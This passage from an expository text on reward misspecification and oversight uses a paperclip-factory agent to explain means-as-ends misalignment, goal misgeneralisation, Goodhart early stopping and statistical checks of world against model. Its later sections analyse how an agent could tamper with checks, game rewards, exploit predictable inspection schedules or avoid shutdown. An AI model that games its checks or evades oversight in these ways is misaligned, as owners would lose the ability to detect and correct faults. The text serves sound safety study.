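The reward also contributed to the collapse. It penalised deaths, which made avoiding fights attractive, and removing that penalty delayed the collapse by about ten updates. The policy won 70% of its games on one side but none on the other. When the game's built-in opponent played itself, it won every game on the first side and none on the second. These results come from one game and one author, but the untouched test games make the improvement credible.

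Those test games also show the optimiser's curse affecting a check on reality. The version that started the retraining had looked best in the games used for selection, winning 45% of them, but it won only 34% of new games. Real results can be lucky, and choosing the best of many favours the lucky ones. An owner who tries ten machine settings for an hour each should run the winner again before relying on its result.

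### Caution about uncertain states

Fresh data can be expensive. Kieto's system played about 46,000 real games, most of them to choose between versions of the policy. A cheaper remedy is to make the agent cautious where its model is likely to be wrong. An agent can train several models on different samples of its data, a set known as an ensemble, and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. It then subtracts a penalty for disagreement from each plan's predicted value. Suppose five models predict the factory's hourly output at two speeds:

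| Speed | Five predictions | Average | Average minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 970, 975, 980, 985, 990 | 980 | 973 |
| Double | 400, 900, 1,200, 1,450, 1,500 | 1,090 | 685 |

An agent that uses the average will double the speed, while a pessimistic agent won't. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) applies a similar idea by estimating where the model is reliable and adapting its rollouts accordingly.

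Both methods depend on some sign that the models' predictions are unreliable. If none of the training data includes a machine overheating, all five models might predict 1,500 at double speed, and the penalty would be close to zero. Ha and Schmidhuber also say that uncertainty estimates help but don't fully solve the problem. Fresh data collected at double speed would expose the error even if the models agreed.

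Pessimism can also make an agent reject a good plan because its outcome is uncertain. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of models for robots, leaves open how strictly to filter imagined experience, since a strict threshold discards useful experience while a loose one admits states the model can't predict. Similarly, if doubling the speed would increase production, a pessimistic factory agent may never find out, because it avoids the trial that would settle the question.

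Disagreement between the models can instead guide the agent's experiments. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest rewarding an agent for visiting places where its model predicts badly, so that it collects the data the model lacks. The factory agent could run one machine at double speed for ten minutes, with the owner standing by, and retrain all five models on the result before choosing a speed for the rest of the day.

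## Means pursued as if they were ends

An agent can have an accurate model and no interest in fooling its sensors, and still make few paperclips, because its goal includes something that is useful only for making them. Instrumental overoptimisation is pursuing a means past the point where it serves the end. The factory agent would do this if it kept buying wire after it had more than its machines could ever use.

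People also pursue means as if they were ends. Yudkowsky's essay *Lost Purposes* (2007) describes a university student working hard on material that they neither intend to use nor find interesting. The student wants a well-paid job, which requires a degree, which requires an earlier degree, which requires the class. Everyday language hides the difference between wanting the job and wanting the class. Another of his essays, *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, points out that we use the word "want" both for saving a sister's life and for giving her penicillin.

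An observer has to know the end before judging that a means has replaced it. A reader commenting on *Lost Purposes* warns that an organisation that seems to have lost its purpose may have had a different one. A school, for example, might exist to sort students rather than to teach them.

### An agent that never stops preparing

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove that giving a little credit to a means can lead an agent to the worst possible result. Their example has three states. In a factory version, the reward is the daily change in the number of crates of good paperclips:

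- Waiting (reward 0): the agent orders wire, which arrives with probability ε = 0.01 each day.
- Preparing (reward −1): the agent sets up the machine, and testing it spoils one crate from the store.
- Producing (reward M = 100): the machine makes 100 crates and uses up the wire, so the factory goes back to waiting.

After a day of preparing, the agent can produce or prepare again. The best policy is to prepare once and then produce. An agent following it waits 100 days on average, prepares for one day and produces for one, so it gains 99 crates every 102 days, or 0.97 a day. The worst policy is to keep preparing, which loses a crate every day.

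Suppose the owner likes to see the machine ready and sets the reward for preparing at M/20, or 5, leaving the other rewards as they were.

| Policy | True average per day | Average per day under the owner's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare once, then produce | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Keep preparing | −1 | 5 |
| Never order wire | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximises the owner's reward will prepare the machine for ever. It earns a credit of 5 for each day of preparing and 20 times as much for producing, but producing commits it to another long wait. Any credit above 0.99, about 1% of the reward for producing, has the same effect.

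### How little confusion it takes

Marklund and colleagues describe this kind of mistake as conflating reward and value. The reward of a state is what the agent gets for being in it. Its value also includes what the agent can expect afterwards if it acts as well as possible. To calculate it, they subtract the best policy's average reward from the reward at every step and add up the results. With waiting as the zero point, the factory's figures are:

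| State | Reward | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 |
| Preparing | −1 | 97.1 |
| Producing | 100 | 99.0 |

Preparing has almost as high a value as producing because production is only a day away. A proxy reward conflates the two quantities if it is a weighted average of them, apart from its scale and zero point:

c × proxy + k = (1 − β) × reward + β × value

Here c is any positive number and k is any number, since neither affects which policy is best. The weight β, which is above 0 and at most 1, is the degree of conflation. The agent prefers endless preparation once β exceeds about 0.02, and the owner's reward has a β of about 0.06.

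Theorem 1 generalises this. However small the minimum degree of conflation, the agent stays at the means for ever if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof, in Marklund and colleagues' appendix, uses M > 9/β² and ε < β/3. For β = 0.1, that means M above 900 and ε below about 0.033. These limits are conservative, since the factory agent fails with much smaller values of both M and β.

The theorem doesn't imply that slight conflation is harmful in every environment. If wire always arrived the day after the agent ordered it, a full cycle would take three days. Under the owner's reward, producing whenever possible would then average 35 a day, compared with 5 for endless preparation, and the agent would behave well. According to Marklund and colleagues, an environment is dangerous when the agent can't often return to high-reward states and can easily remain in a state that has high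 value but a reward well below average.

### Learning the error from people's choices

Designers often reward a means on purpose, because an agent learns faster when it gets some reward along the way. An agent can also mistake a means for an end without anyone intending it, if it learns its reward from what people choose. Marklund and colleagues imagine an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, the assistant should cook more of them, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

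A common method of reward learning shows people two short stretches of behaviour, A and B, and asks which they prefer. It assumes that

P(A preferred) = σ(total reward in A − total reward in B)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. But people also care about where each stretch leaves off. In Marklund and colleagues' model of human choice, a person adds the value of the final state to each total.

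Suppose the owner compares two days that both begin with the factory waiting, one leading to preparing and the other to more waiting. The common starting point cancels out, so the owner's preference depends on the difference in value, which is 97.1. The learning method has no term for value, so it counts the whole difference as reward. The learned reward for preparing is therefore 97.1 higher than for waiting, as if preparing were worth that much more for its own sake.

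Theorem 2 states the general result. If the method has unlimited comparisons of single steps, and these link all the states, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant. This is complete conflation, with β = 1. According to Theorem 3, an agent that maximises this reward in the three-state example will stay at the means whenever

M > (1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²)

With ε = 0.01, the agent fails whenever M exceeds 1.01. Production is worth the lost crate whenever M exceeds 1, so the agent fails in nearly every version of this factory where production is worthwhile.

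These theorems assume that people know the true value of every state, but a factory owner wouldn't. Marklund and colleagues also expect that real learned rewards will rarely fit their exact definition of conflation, and they leave a theorem about more complex environments to future work. Their best evidence outside the example is an experiment by Ibarz and others (2018) with Atari games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must use a ladder to fetch a key and finish the level. An agent with a learned reward stayed at the top of the ladder, where that reward was high. It could stay there indefinitely, but finishing the level ended the game.

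Hand-written rewards have led to similar results. In a boat race, designers rewarded an agent for hitting targets along the course, and it circled the same targets without completing a lap. An agent rewarded for steering a bicycle closer to its destination learned to ride around the destination instead of reaching it.

Marklund and colleagues also describe how the mistake could make an agent avoid being switched off. If its owner's end goal is for it to shut down, steps towards shutdown have high value, and a reward function that conflates means with ends rewards the steps themselves. The agent may then stay on to keep taking those steps. This differs from the usual argument, in which an agent stays on because that helps it reach some other goal.

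Designers can reward progress without leading the agent to treat it as an end. Marklund and colleagues point to a method by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) that leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. In the factory, the owner could give the agent a reward of 5 when it moves from waiting to preparing and subtract 5 when it moves on to producing. These amounts cancel over each cycle, and a second day of preparing earns no extra reward.

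Another option is to score each action by how far it falls short of the best one available. After a day of preparing, producing would score 0 and preparing again would score about −2. Knox and others (2024) noted that such scores preserve the best policy when they are exact, but agents did badly in their experiments when the learned scores were approximate.

### What a check would find

A world-state check will find no mismatch in the agent that keeps preparing, because the agent's records and predictions are accurate. Its log correctly lists the machine as ready, and its model correctly predicts that the store will lose a crate a day. Its plan has the predicted results, unlike a plan that exploits an error in the model.

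The agent would pass the Friday weighing for the same reason if the owner only compared the scale reading with the log. To find the fault, the owner must compare the weight with what the factory should have produced, which requires some knowledge of how production works. The best policy loses one crate before each production run, so a second lost crate in a row is already a sign that something is wrong.

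The owner would take longer to detect the problem if preparing used no crates, because the stock would then stay level, as it does when the agent really is waiting for wire. The chance that no wire arrives in 100 days is about 0.37, so an owner who looked only at the stock might suspect nothing for months. Asking what had happened to the last delivery of wire as well would reveal the problem much sooner.

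Finding the fault doesn't correct it, because the agent already has the information that it is making no paperclips, and its reward doesn't depend on making them. Somebody has to change the reward, but if the new reward is based on a count of paperclips, the agent can optimise the count instead of making paperclips.

### Keys and chests

An agent can also learn to pursue a means even when it earns reward only for the end. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in mazes containing keys and chests. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, which it did by reaching them with a key, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting.

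The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless. The agent still routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although this delayed its reward. Occasionally it even tried to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which were only a display of those it already held.

Langosco and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its reward expressed. They say this can happen only if training is varied enough for the agent to learn general skills, and some proxy correlates with the intended goal in training but not in the new situation. An agent is more likely to learn the proxy if the proxy is easier to recognise than the intended goal or gives more frequent feedback. For example, a factory agent trained while wire was scarce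 might learn to buy every reel it could find, and keep doing so after wire became plentiful.

Langosco and colleagues infer the agent's goal from its behaviour and accept that other goals might explain that behaviour equally well. Their formal definition requires only that the behaviour looks more like the pursuit of some goal than like a fixed routine.

More varied training can help. In a platform game, the coin that earned the reward was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the agent learned to run right whether or not the coin was there. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. This fix is easy once a designer knows which feature to vary, but in the factory, someone would have to think of training the agent with too much wire.

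These experiments used small networks and arcade games, but later work treats the failure as a general consequence of learning from limited data. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that most of the rules that fit any finite set of training cases give wrong answers on some other inputs. They expect some inputs to keep causing misgeneralisation as models and datasets grow. Only a change in conditions would reveal the wrong goal, as with the robot arm that was too short to reach the counter.

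### When to stop optimising

Even a faulty proxy usually improves results at first, so the owner might train the agent on it and stop before the harm begins. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied when this works. They generated many small tasks, including gridworlds and random environments, and gave each a true reward and a series of proxies at different distances from it. They optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and later fell. This figure counts even small falls and depends on how they generated the tasks and proxies, so it doesn't estimate how often practical systems fail.

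The explanation is geometric. Each policy corresponds to a point that records how often the agent takes each action in each state. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, and a reward is a direction in the same space. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction from inside the solid improves both. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow that face. The new direction still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward.

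The early-stopping rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when

gain in proxy reward / distance moved < sin θ × |R|

where |R| is the length of the proxy reward as an arrow in this space. Past that point, the true reward would fall for at least one of the rewards within the angle θ.

The three-state factory shows how much depends on θ. If each policy is represented by the share of time it spends in each state, the owner's reward points only about 3 degrees away from the true one. Suppose training starts from a policy of never ordering wire and always follows the steepest path. The rule then gives these results:

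| Limit on the angle that the owner assumes | Where training ends |
|---|---|
| Below about 2 degrees | Preparing for ever |
| Between about 2 and 32 degrees | Preparing once, then producing |
| Above about 33 degrees | Never ordering wire |

Trusting the proxy reward too much gives the owner the worst policy, but an owner who trusts it too little gets no paperclips. The safe range in this factory is wide, but the owner can't use the proxy reward to find it.

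In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the true reward, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment, because it guards against the worst case. They recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall is essential. If the assumed limit is too low, the agent may do as badly as it would without the rule.

The limit has to come from evidence about the end. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the data used to learn the reward, or directly if somebody can judge true performance at some expense. The factory owner, for example, could count the paperclips that several policies actually make. Karwowski and colleagues also suggest using the rule to decide when to gather more information about the true reward. Training would pause when the rule's condition was met, and resume after the owner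 had counted the crates and corrected the reward. The check would then happen when the proxy had become unreliable, rather than on a fixed day.

Maier and colleagues are more pessimistic. They call for a principled limit on the optimisation of general-purpose AI systems, arguing that nobody can locate in advance the point where Goodhart's law takes over. Karwowski and colleagues' rule doesn't locate that point either, since it only stops optimisation early enough for every reward within the assumed angle. The rule is useful for general-purpose systems only if someone can justify an angle for them, and the experiments with small tasks don't show whether anyone can.

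### Proxies that leave something out

A 2020 model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell covers a broader kind of proxy failure. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the model's basic result but objects to the condition under which they say proxies do harm. In the model, the world has several features, such as the quantity and quality of a factory's output. True utility depends on all of them, but the proxy on only some. Every feature uses resources and has a lowest possible level.

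Maximising the proxy drives every feature it omits to its lowest level. If an omitted feature were above that level, the agent could reduce it slightly and use the resources saved to increase a feature that the proxy counts. This would raise the proxy, so the proxy can't have been at its maximum.

This doesn't yet show that the outcome is bad, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called Compactness. It requires that, for any level of utility, the feasible states with at least that much utility form a closed and bounded set, even when the features' minimum levels are ignored. Under this condition, they prove that maximising the proxy can push true utility below any given level if the minimum level of some omitted feature is low enough.

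Neth objects that Compactness is too weak to show that things get worse in a given case. In his example, utility is the sum of happiness x and beauty y, the proxy counts only happiness, neither can fall below 0, and resources limit them to

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Maximising the proxy gives x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. Utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world starts with 3 of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it starts with 2 of each. Compactness holds in both cases.

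He also objects that the condition is too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound. One can rescale the utility in the example to lie between 0 and 1 without changing the ranking of states. Maximising the proxy then does the same damage as before, but Compactness no longer holds.

Both objections succeed against Compactness as an account of ordinary proxy failure, but they don't refute the original theorem. The theorem concerns unlimited losses, which a utility function with a floor can't produce. An owner is more likely to ask whether the proxy will leave the factory worse off than it is today.

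Neth's condition of Actual Balance addresses that question. It holds when at least one feature omitted from the proxy is now above its lowest level, and every attainable state with that feature at its lowest level is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy must then end in a loss. The example satisfies the condition when it starts with 3 of each feature but not when it starts with 2. The condition comes close to assuming its conclusion, because the basic result already says that the omitted feature will fall to its lowest level. Its advantage is that an owner could judge whether it holds in a particular case.

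The condition is easy to meet when an agent pursues only a means. Suppose true utility depends only on the number of paperclips, and the proxy depends only on the amount of wire. By the basic result, the number of paperclips falls to its minimum, so the factory ends up worse off if it currently has more than the minimum. The agent that never stops preparing is different because it is still rewarded for production. It fails because production is followed by a long wait, and Neth's version of the model doesn't include how long anything takes.

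Neth also compares the utility lost by optimising a proxy with the utility used up in measuring what matters. In his example, the best achievable state has a utility of about 6.64, which is 2.4 more than the proxy achieves. Measuring and maximising true utility would be worthwhile if it used up less than 2.4. This holds even when the world starts with 2 of each feature and optimising the proxy improves on that starting state.

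A less demanding remedy is to stop the agent when true utility begins to fall, then look for a better proxy. The owner would only need to know whether things were getting better or worse. Neth warns that this can be hard to tell if the effects are delayed or something else is causing the change. In the three-state factory, even the best policy loses a crate before each production run. An owner who stopped the agent at the first loss would get no paperclips, so the rule has to allow for one lost crate and stop the agent at the second.

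## Periodic checks of the world against the model

To stop the agent after two lost crates in a row, the owner has to count the crates often enough to notice the second loss. This count is a world-state check. Whether it protects the factory depends on choices that an instruction like "check the store regularly" leaves open.

### The parts of a check

The Friday weighing involves five choices, and the owner could get any of them wrong.

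| Part | In the Friday weighing | A way to get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The reading | Weight of the crates | Sand can weigh as much as paperclips |
| The reader | The owner, using a scale the agent can't reach | The agent reads the scale and reports the figure |
| The comparison | The weight that the log implies | An accurate log matches even if the factory makes nothing |
| The interval | Seven days | A jam on Saturday lasts almost a week |
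| The response | The owner looks for the cause of any mismatch | The agent edits the log until it matches |

How an agent responds to a discrepancy is easy to neglect. Suppose it calculates from its log that it has 400,000 paperclips, but calculates 390,000 from their weight. If it only replaces the log's figure with the scale's, its record may be accurate again, but whatever caused the loss continues. If the roof leaked, someone has to mend it, and the agent should raise the probability its model gives to leaks. If the scale was faulty, the log was right and replacing its figure introduced an error.

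### Checking before each step

Designers of early robot planners had to decide what a check should compare and what should follow a mismatch. In the early 1970s, a program called PLANEX supervised a wheeled robot at Stanford Research Institute. It received its plans from another program, STRIPS, which described every action by the conditions it needs and the changes it makes. According to *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972), PLANEX had to determine at every step whether the plan had produced the expected results so far, which part still needed doing, and whether the robot could do that part in the present state of the world.

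To answer them, PLANEX keeps a list of conditions for each point in the plan, called a kernel. If everything in the kernel holds, the rest of the plan should work. A kernel also covers what later steps will need, unless a step in between will supply it. Suppose the factory agent plans to load wire, fill a crate and take the crate to the store:

| Conditions, in the order PLANEX would test them | Next action |
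|---|---|
| A full crate is in the store | Stop |
| A full crate is at the machine, and the store has room | Take the crate to the store |
| Wire is loaded, the machine is clear, an empty crate is in place, and the store has room | Fill the crate |
| A reel is beside the machine, the machine is clear, an empty crate is in place, and the store has room | Load the wire |
| None of the above | Make a new plan |

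PLANEX starts at the goal and works backwards until it finds a kernel that holds. The robot therefore skips steps whose results already exist and repeats steps that failed. If the wire slips off after loading, the agent loads it again. If the store fills up, the agent makes a new plan before it fills a crate that it has nowhere to put. Fikes and colleagues considered replanning after every step, but judged it too inefficient.

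PLANEX tests these conditions by trying to prove them from the robot's model, so the test is only as accurate as the model. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, illustrates this with an imagined run in which the robot must push three boxes together. Its model puts one box in the wrong place, omits another and shows a closed door as open. PLANEX can't detect these errors beforehand. The robot sets off, bumps into the box missing from its model, photographs it and adds it. It then reaches the place where the misplaced box should be, touches nothing, takes another picture and corrects the position. The model now shows that this box is already beside one of the others, so PLANEX skips a push. Later the robot finds the door closed and plans a route through two other doors.

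All three corrections came from the robot's sensors while it was acting. An error that no action exposed would have stayed in the model. An error about the goal is worse, because PLANEX tests the goal first. If the factory agent's model wrongly includes a full crate in the store, the agent will stop work without checking the store. The agent therefore has to take a fresh reading of whatever matters most as part of the test before each step, and it should take one before it declares the job finished.

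### How large a mismatch matters

Real readings never match predictions exactly, so the owner needs a rule for when a difference is too large. Engineers have one in the Kalman filter, a standard method of tracking a changing quantity through noisy readings. The filter predicts each reading before it arrives, along with how far off the prediction is likely to be. The difference between the reading and the prediction is called the innovation. *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) uses it to detect faulty robots in a team. For a single quantity that the instrument measures directly, the test statistic is

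d = (reading − prediction)² / (P + R)

where P is the variance of the prediction and R the variance of the instrument's noise. If the filter's assumptions are correct, d averages 1 and exceeds 6.63 only 1% of the time.

Suppose the agent predicts 9,800 new paperclips with a standard deviation of 60, and the owner's counting method has a standard deviation of 80. The variances P and R are then 3,600 and 6,400, which sum to 10,000. A count of 9,650 gives d = 2.25, which is unremarkable, and the filter moves its estimate towards the count by the fraction P / (P + R) of the gap, to 9,746. A count of 9,500 gives d = 9, which a correct model would produce about once in 370 counts. The owner should then suspect a fault and not just average the two figures.

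*Online tests of Kalman filter consistency* points out that the test can run while the system is working and doesn't require knowledge of the true state. This makes it practical, but it also means the test only compares a model with a reading, so d stays small if the model and the instrument err in the same direction.

A vague prediction also passes easily. If the agent gave its prediction a standard deviation of 1,000, a count could fall 2,000 short and d would still be below 4. An owner can detect this by averaging d over many readings. As *Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation* (2021) explains, an average above 1 means the filter is overconfident or biased, and an average below 1 means it overestimates its uncertainty.

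The average of d has to include readings that are far from the prediction. Tracking systems often discard these, and *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) shows that the usual interpretation of d then no longer holds for the readings that remain. Suppose a system discards any reading so far from the prediction that only 5% of readings would be that far off if the model were correct. For a correct model, the average of d over the remaining readings is about 0.76. If the real variance is twice the model's estimate, the average is about 0.99, so the wrong model looks almost perfect while the correct one seems to overestimate the variance. The error can still be detected from the share of readings discarded, which rises from 5% to about 17%.

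One large mismatch may be due to chance, so the robot-team system responds in stages. It marks a robot as suspect after several triggers in a row and as faulty after a longer run, and it clears the robot only after a run of normal readings. With a 1% false-alarm rate and independent errors, the chance that three given consecutive checks all trigger falsely is about one in a million. But if the owner checks hourly and a fault loses 100 paperclips an hour, waiting two more hours for the third trigger loses another 200. The system also stops declaring new faults while its uncertainty exceeds a set limit. In the factory, a long period of such uncertainty would be a good reason for a fresh count.

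### How often to check

Checking too often wastes machine time, and checking too rarely lets faults run on. Suppose faults arise at a rate of λ per hour, each loses L paperclips an hour until someone finds it, and each check uses up machine time worth c paperclips. With τ hours between checks, the factory loses c/τ an hour to checking. About λτ faults arise in each interval. On average they begin halfway through it, so each lasts τ/2 hours and loses Lτ/2. Dividing the total by the length of the interval gives

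average loss per hour = c/τ + λLτ/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The sum is smallest where c/τ² = λL/2, so the best interval is

τ = √(2c / (λL))

With λ = 0.01, L = 100 and c = 50, this is √100, or 10 hours.

| Hours between checks | Lost to checks, per hour | Lost to faults, per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.5 | 50.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
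| 20 | 2.5 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 168 (every Friday) | 0.3 | 84 | 84.3 |

The formula assumes that several faults can be present at once and that their losses add up. If the machine can only be jammed or not jammed, the best interval is slightly longer, about 10.3 hours. The agent with the broken counter lost 980 paperclips an hour to a jam, so the formula gives an interval of 3.2 hours, close to the three hours the agent chose.

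Because of the square root, moderate mistakes about the fault rate do little damage. An agent that thinks faults are four times rarer than they are will check half as often as it should and lose 25% more than it would with the correct rate. If it underestimates the rate a hundredfold, it will lose about five times as much. To guard against an agent that rules out faults altogether, an owner can require a check at least every 20 hours, whatever the agent believes. If the agent turns out to be right, the rule will have wasted only 2.5 paperclips an hour.

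A check can miss faults that a later one finds. If each check finds only half of the faults present, a fault lasts one and a half intervals on average, and the best interval falls to 5.8 hours. A weaker check therefore needs to run more often, unless it always misses the same faults, in which case repeating it wastes machine time.

A fixed timetable also lets the agent know when it won't be checked. The owner could check at random times, with the same chance in every hour. A fault would then last τ hours on average instead of τ/2, so the best average interval would be 7.1 hours and the loss would rise from 10 to 14.1 paperclips an hour. Random checks are worth this extra loss only if the agent might behave differently before a scheduled check.

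Evidence can also prompt a check before the next scheduled one. A run of high values of d would be a suitable trigger, as long as scheduled checks still happen without it. Hibbard similarly proposed that prediction accuracy might regulate the alternation between learning and acting.

### Agents that pay to observe

The formula treats every hour alike, but an agent can often tell when an observation would be most useful. Krale, Simão and Jansen (2023), in *Act-Then-Measure*, studied agents that choose both an action and whether to pay c to see the resulting state exactly. They define the value of measuring as

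−c + γ Σ b′(s) × [Q(s, best action in s) − Q(s, best action without measuring)]

Here b′(s) is the agent's probability that its action will lead to state s, Q is the total reward it expects after taking an action in that state, and γ is the weight of the next step relative to this one. The bracketed term is the reward the agent loses in state s by choosing its next action without measuring. Suppose there are two possible states, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and a different action earns 1 in each and 0 in the other. Without measuring, the agent takes the action suited to the likelier state and earns 0.8 on average. If it measures, it earns 1 − c, so measuring is worthwhile when c is below 0.2.

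Krale and colleagues simplify the calculation by having their agent choose its action as if all uncertainty will disappear at the next step, before it decides whether to measure. They prove that this shortcut never loses more than the penalty for measuring at every step.

An earlier learning method always learns never to measure, however small the measurement penalty c is. It stores two values for each action, one with a measurement and one without. After each step it updates both from the same reward and the same predicted next state, but subtracts c from the value with a measurement. That value therefore always ends up lower by c, since the updates leave out the better decisions that an observation makes possible.

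Better methods also measure too little. In one test, measuring was worthwhile as long as the penalty for it was no more than 0.16. At a penalty of 0.10, an agent that measured well could average 0.875, compared with 0.80 for never measuring. The best version of the new method averaged 0.86, while a method that used a general POMDP planner didn't measure at all and averaged 0.81. All the methods stopped measuring at some penalties where it was still worthwhile. The averages come from only five runs each, and Krale and colleagues suggest that slight errors in the learned values could explain the failures, since the gain from measuring was small at those penalties. But an agent whose last hundred checks found nothing would also expect little gain from the next one, so similar errors could lead it to stop checking.

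In all this work, an agent that accepts a penalty for an observation always gets a perfect one. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) relaxes this assumption for agents that accept a penalty to see their reward but sometimes see nothing. Its method still worked when only 5% of attempts succeeded. At that rate an agent needs 20 attempts on average, so a check that normally uses up 50 paperclips would use up 1,000. *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (2025) covers a broader class of problems, in which some actions happen to reveal the state and accepting a penalty for an observation is a special case. For example, the factory agent sees inside a crate whenever it adds paperclips to it, so it may not need a separate inspection.

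### Why the need for checks continues

*Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains when an agent can measure less as it learns. An agent that measures to learn a fixed average, such as the usual reward for an action, needs fewer measurements as its estimate improves. But if it is tracking a hidden state that changes at random, it may always need to keep measuring, even with a perfect model of how the state changes. For example, an agent that knows the machine jams once in 100 hours still can't tell whether it is jammed now without checking.

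A check can also do harm later. Gao and colleagues simulated an app that encourages people to walk more, using 42 simulated users based on real participants' data. The app could survey users to find out how committed they were, but too many surveys made them less responsive to its suggestions. When surveys did no harm, daily surveys worked best. When they did a little harm and commitment made enough difference to what the app should do, choosing when to ask worked better than asking every day or never. When commitment made little difference and surveys did harm, it was better not to ask. A factory would face the same choice if opening a crate to check its contents let in damp.

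Greater uncertainty about its model can also lead a cautious agent to check less. Krale, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Active Measuring under Model Uncertainty*, consider an agent that plans for the worst case its model allows. Suppose that, under its model, the chance of a bad batch of wire is between 10% and 100%. The agent assumes 100%, so it expects a test to reveal nothing new and doesn't test the wire. If the upper limit were 90%, a test might reveal good wire and could be worth doing.

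Their remedy uses two standards. The agent still chooses its actions for the worst case, but it may take extra measurements whenever they would help according to a less pessimistic model. The penalty for each measurement is known, so the most that the extra measurements can waste is also known. The same remedy would help the pessimistic factory agent that never tried the machine at double speed, if it could find a safe way to check what happens at that speed.

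### What a passed check is worth

A check is evidence only if a fault would make a pass less likely. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a fault in the stock, and a physical count catches 95% of faults and gives a false alarm 2% of the time. After the stock passes, the probability of a fault is

(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.98) ≈ 0.0056

or about 0.6%. Now suppose the agent "checks" by rereading its own log and comparing it with its own record of production. It copied both from the same counter, so they agree whether or not the paperclips exist. The probability of a fault stays at 10%, however many times the agent does this. Rereading the log could still catch a copying mistake, but that is a fault in the log.

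Independence also matters between physical checks:

| What the stock has passed | Probability of a fault |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| The agent's rereading of its log | 10% |
| One physical count | 0.56% |
| Two counts with independent errors | 0.03% |
| Two counts, where four-fifths of the faults that one count misses would escape any count | 0.46% |

The last row is probably more realistic than the row above it. If both inspectors look only at the top layer of a crate, the second will catch little that the first missed. An owner who can run two checks should make them as different as possible, for example by weighing the crates and asking customers whether their orders arrived.

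An agent that can influence a check weakens it in the same way. If the agent can get half of the otherwise detectable faults past the count, the chance of a fault after a pass is 5.6%, ten times what it was before. The owner would see the pass rate rise from about 89% to 93%, which would look like an improvement in the factory.

A physical count goes wrong for different reasons from the log, so it is informative when the two agree. This partly answers the sceptic's objection that a check only yields another observation. The objection applies fully only when the agent can influence every reading equally well.

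### Alarms and rewards

An agent's reasons for influencing a check depend on how the result is used. According to Everitt and colleagues' work on reward tampering, if an observation can affect the agent's utility only through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. An agent that uses the count only to decide whether to clear a jam therefore has reason to keep the count accurate. If the count also determines the reward, it can affect the agent's utility in another way, so this rule no longer applies and the agent may have reason to distort the count.

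| Where the result goes | The agent's reason to influence it |
|---|---|
| Only to the agent, which uses it to choose its actions | To make it more accurate |
| Into the agent's reward | To raise the result, through better work or otherwise |
| To an owner whose response helps the agent's goal | To make it more accurate |
| To an owner whose response could hinder the agent's goal | To avoid that response |

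So an agent may interfere with a check even if the check only raises an alarm. An agent that wants paperclips will welcome the alarm if its owner responds by clearing a jam, but may not if the owner responds by replacing its goal.

Rewarding an agent for passing also changes what a pass means. Suppose 1,000 factories each have an agent, 100 of the agents are faulty, and the count catches 95 of those with no false alarms. If the owners use the count only to find faulty agents and then correct the faults, five faulty agents remain. If they instead retrain the 95 until they pass, the retraining will remove the fault in some agents and only the sign of it in others. Nobody knows the proportions in advance, but if two-fifths of the 95 keep a hidden fault, that is 38 agents, or 43 with the five the count missed. Every factory now passes, so the owners can no longer use the count to find the agents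 that are still faulty.

The reward corrected 57 agents without anyone having to diagnose them, but the owners would be wrong to keep treating the count as evidence. They could keep a different check in reserve and never use it for training. If that check caught 95% of the remaining faults, it would find about 41 of the 43. The owners would then have to look for the cause, because retraining the agents until they passed the reserve check would make that check unreliable as evidence too. Kieto's game-playing experiments similarly used separate games for choosing a policy and for testing it.

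### Grading a different action

Sometimes the agent can influence all the available feedback. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed a training method for this case in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. In ordinary training, the agent receives a grade for the action it takes, so an action that corrupts the grade can earn itself a high one. In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to grade the other, and training uses the grade only to adjust how likely the graded action is.

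Suppose the agent is equally likely to run the machine, which deserves a grade of 1, or to interfere with the grading, which deserves 0 but adds 5 to the next grade.

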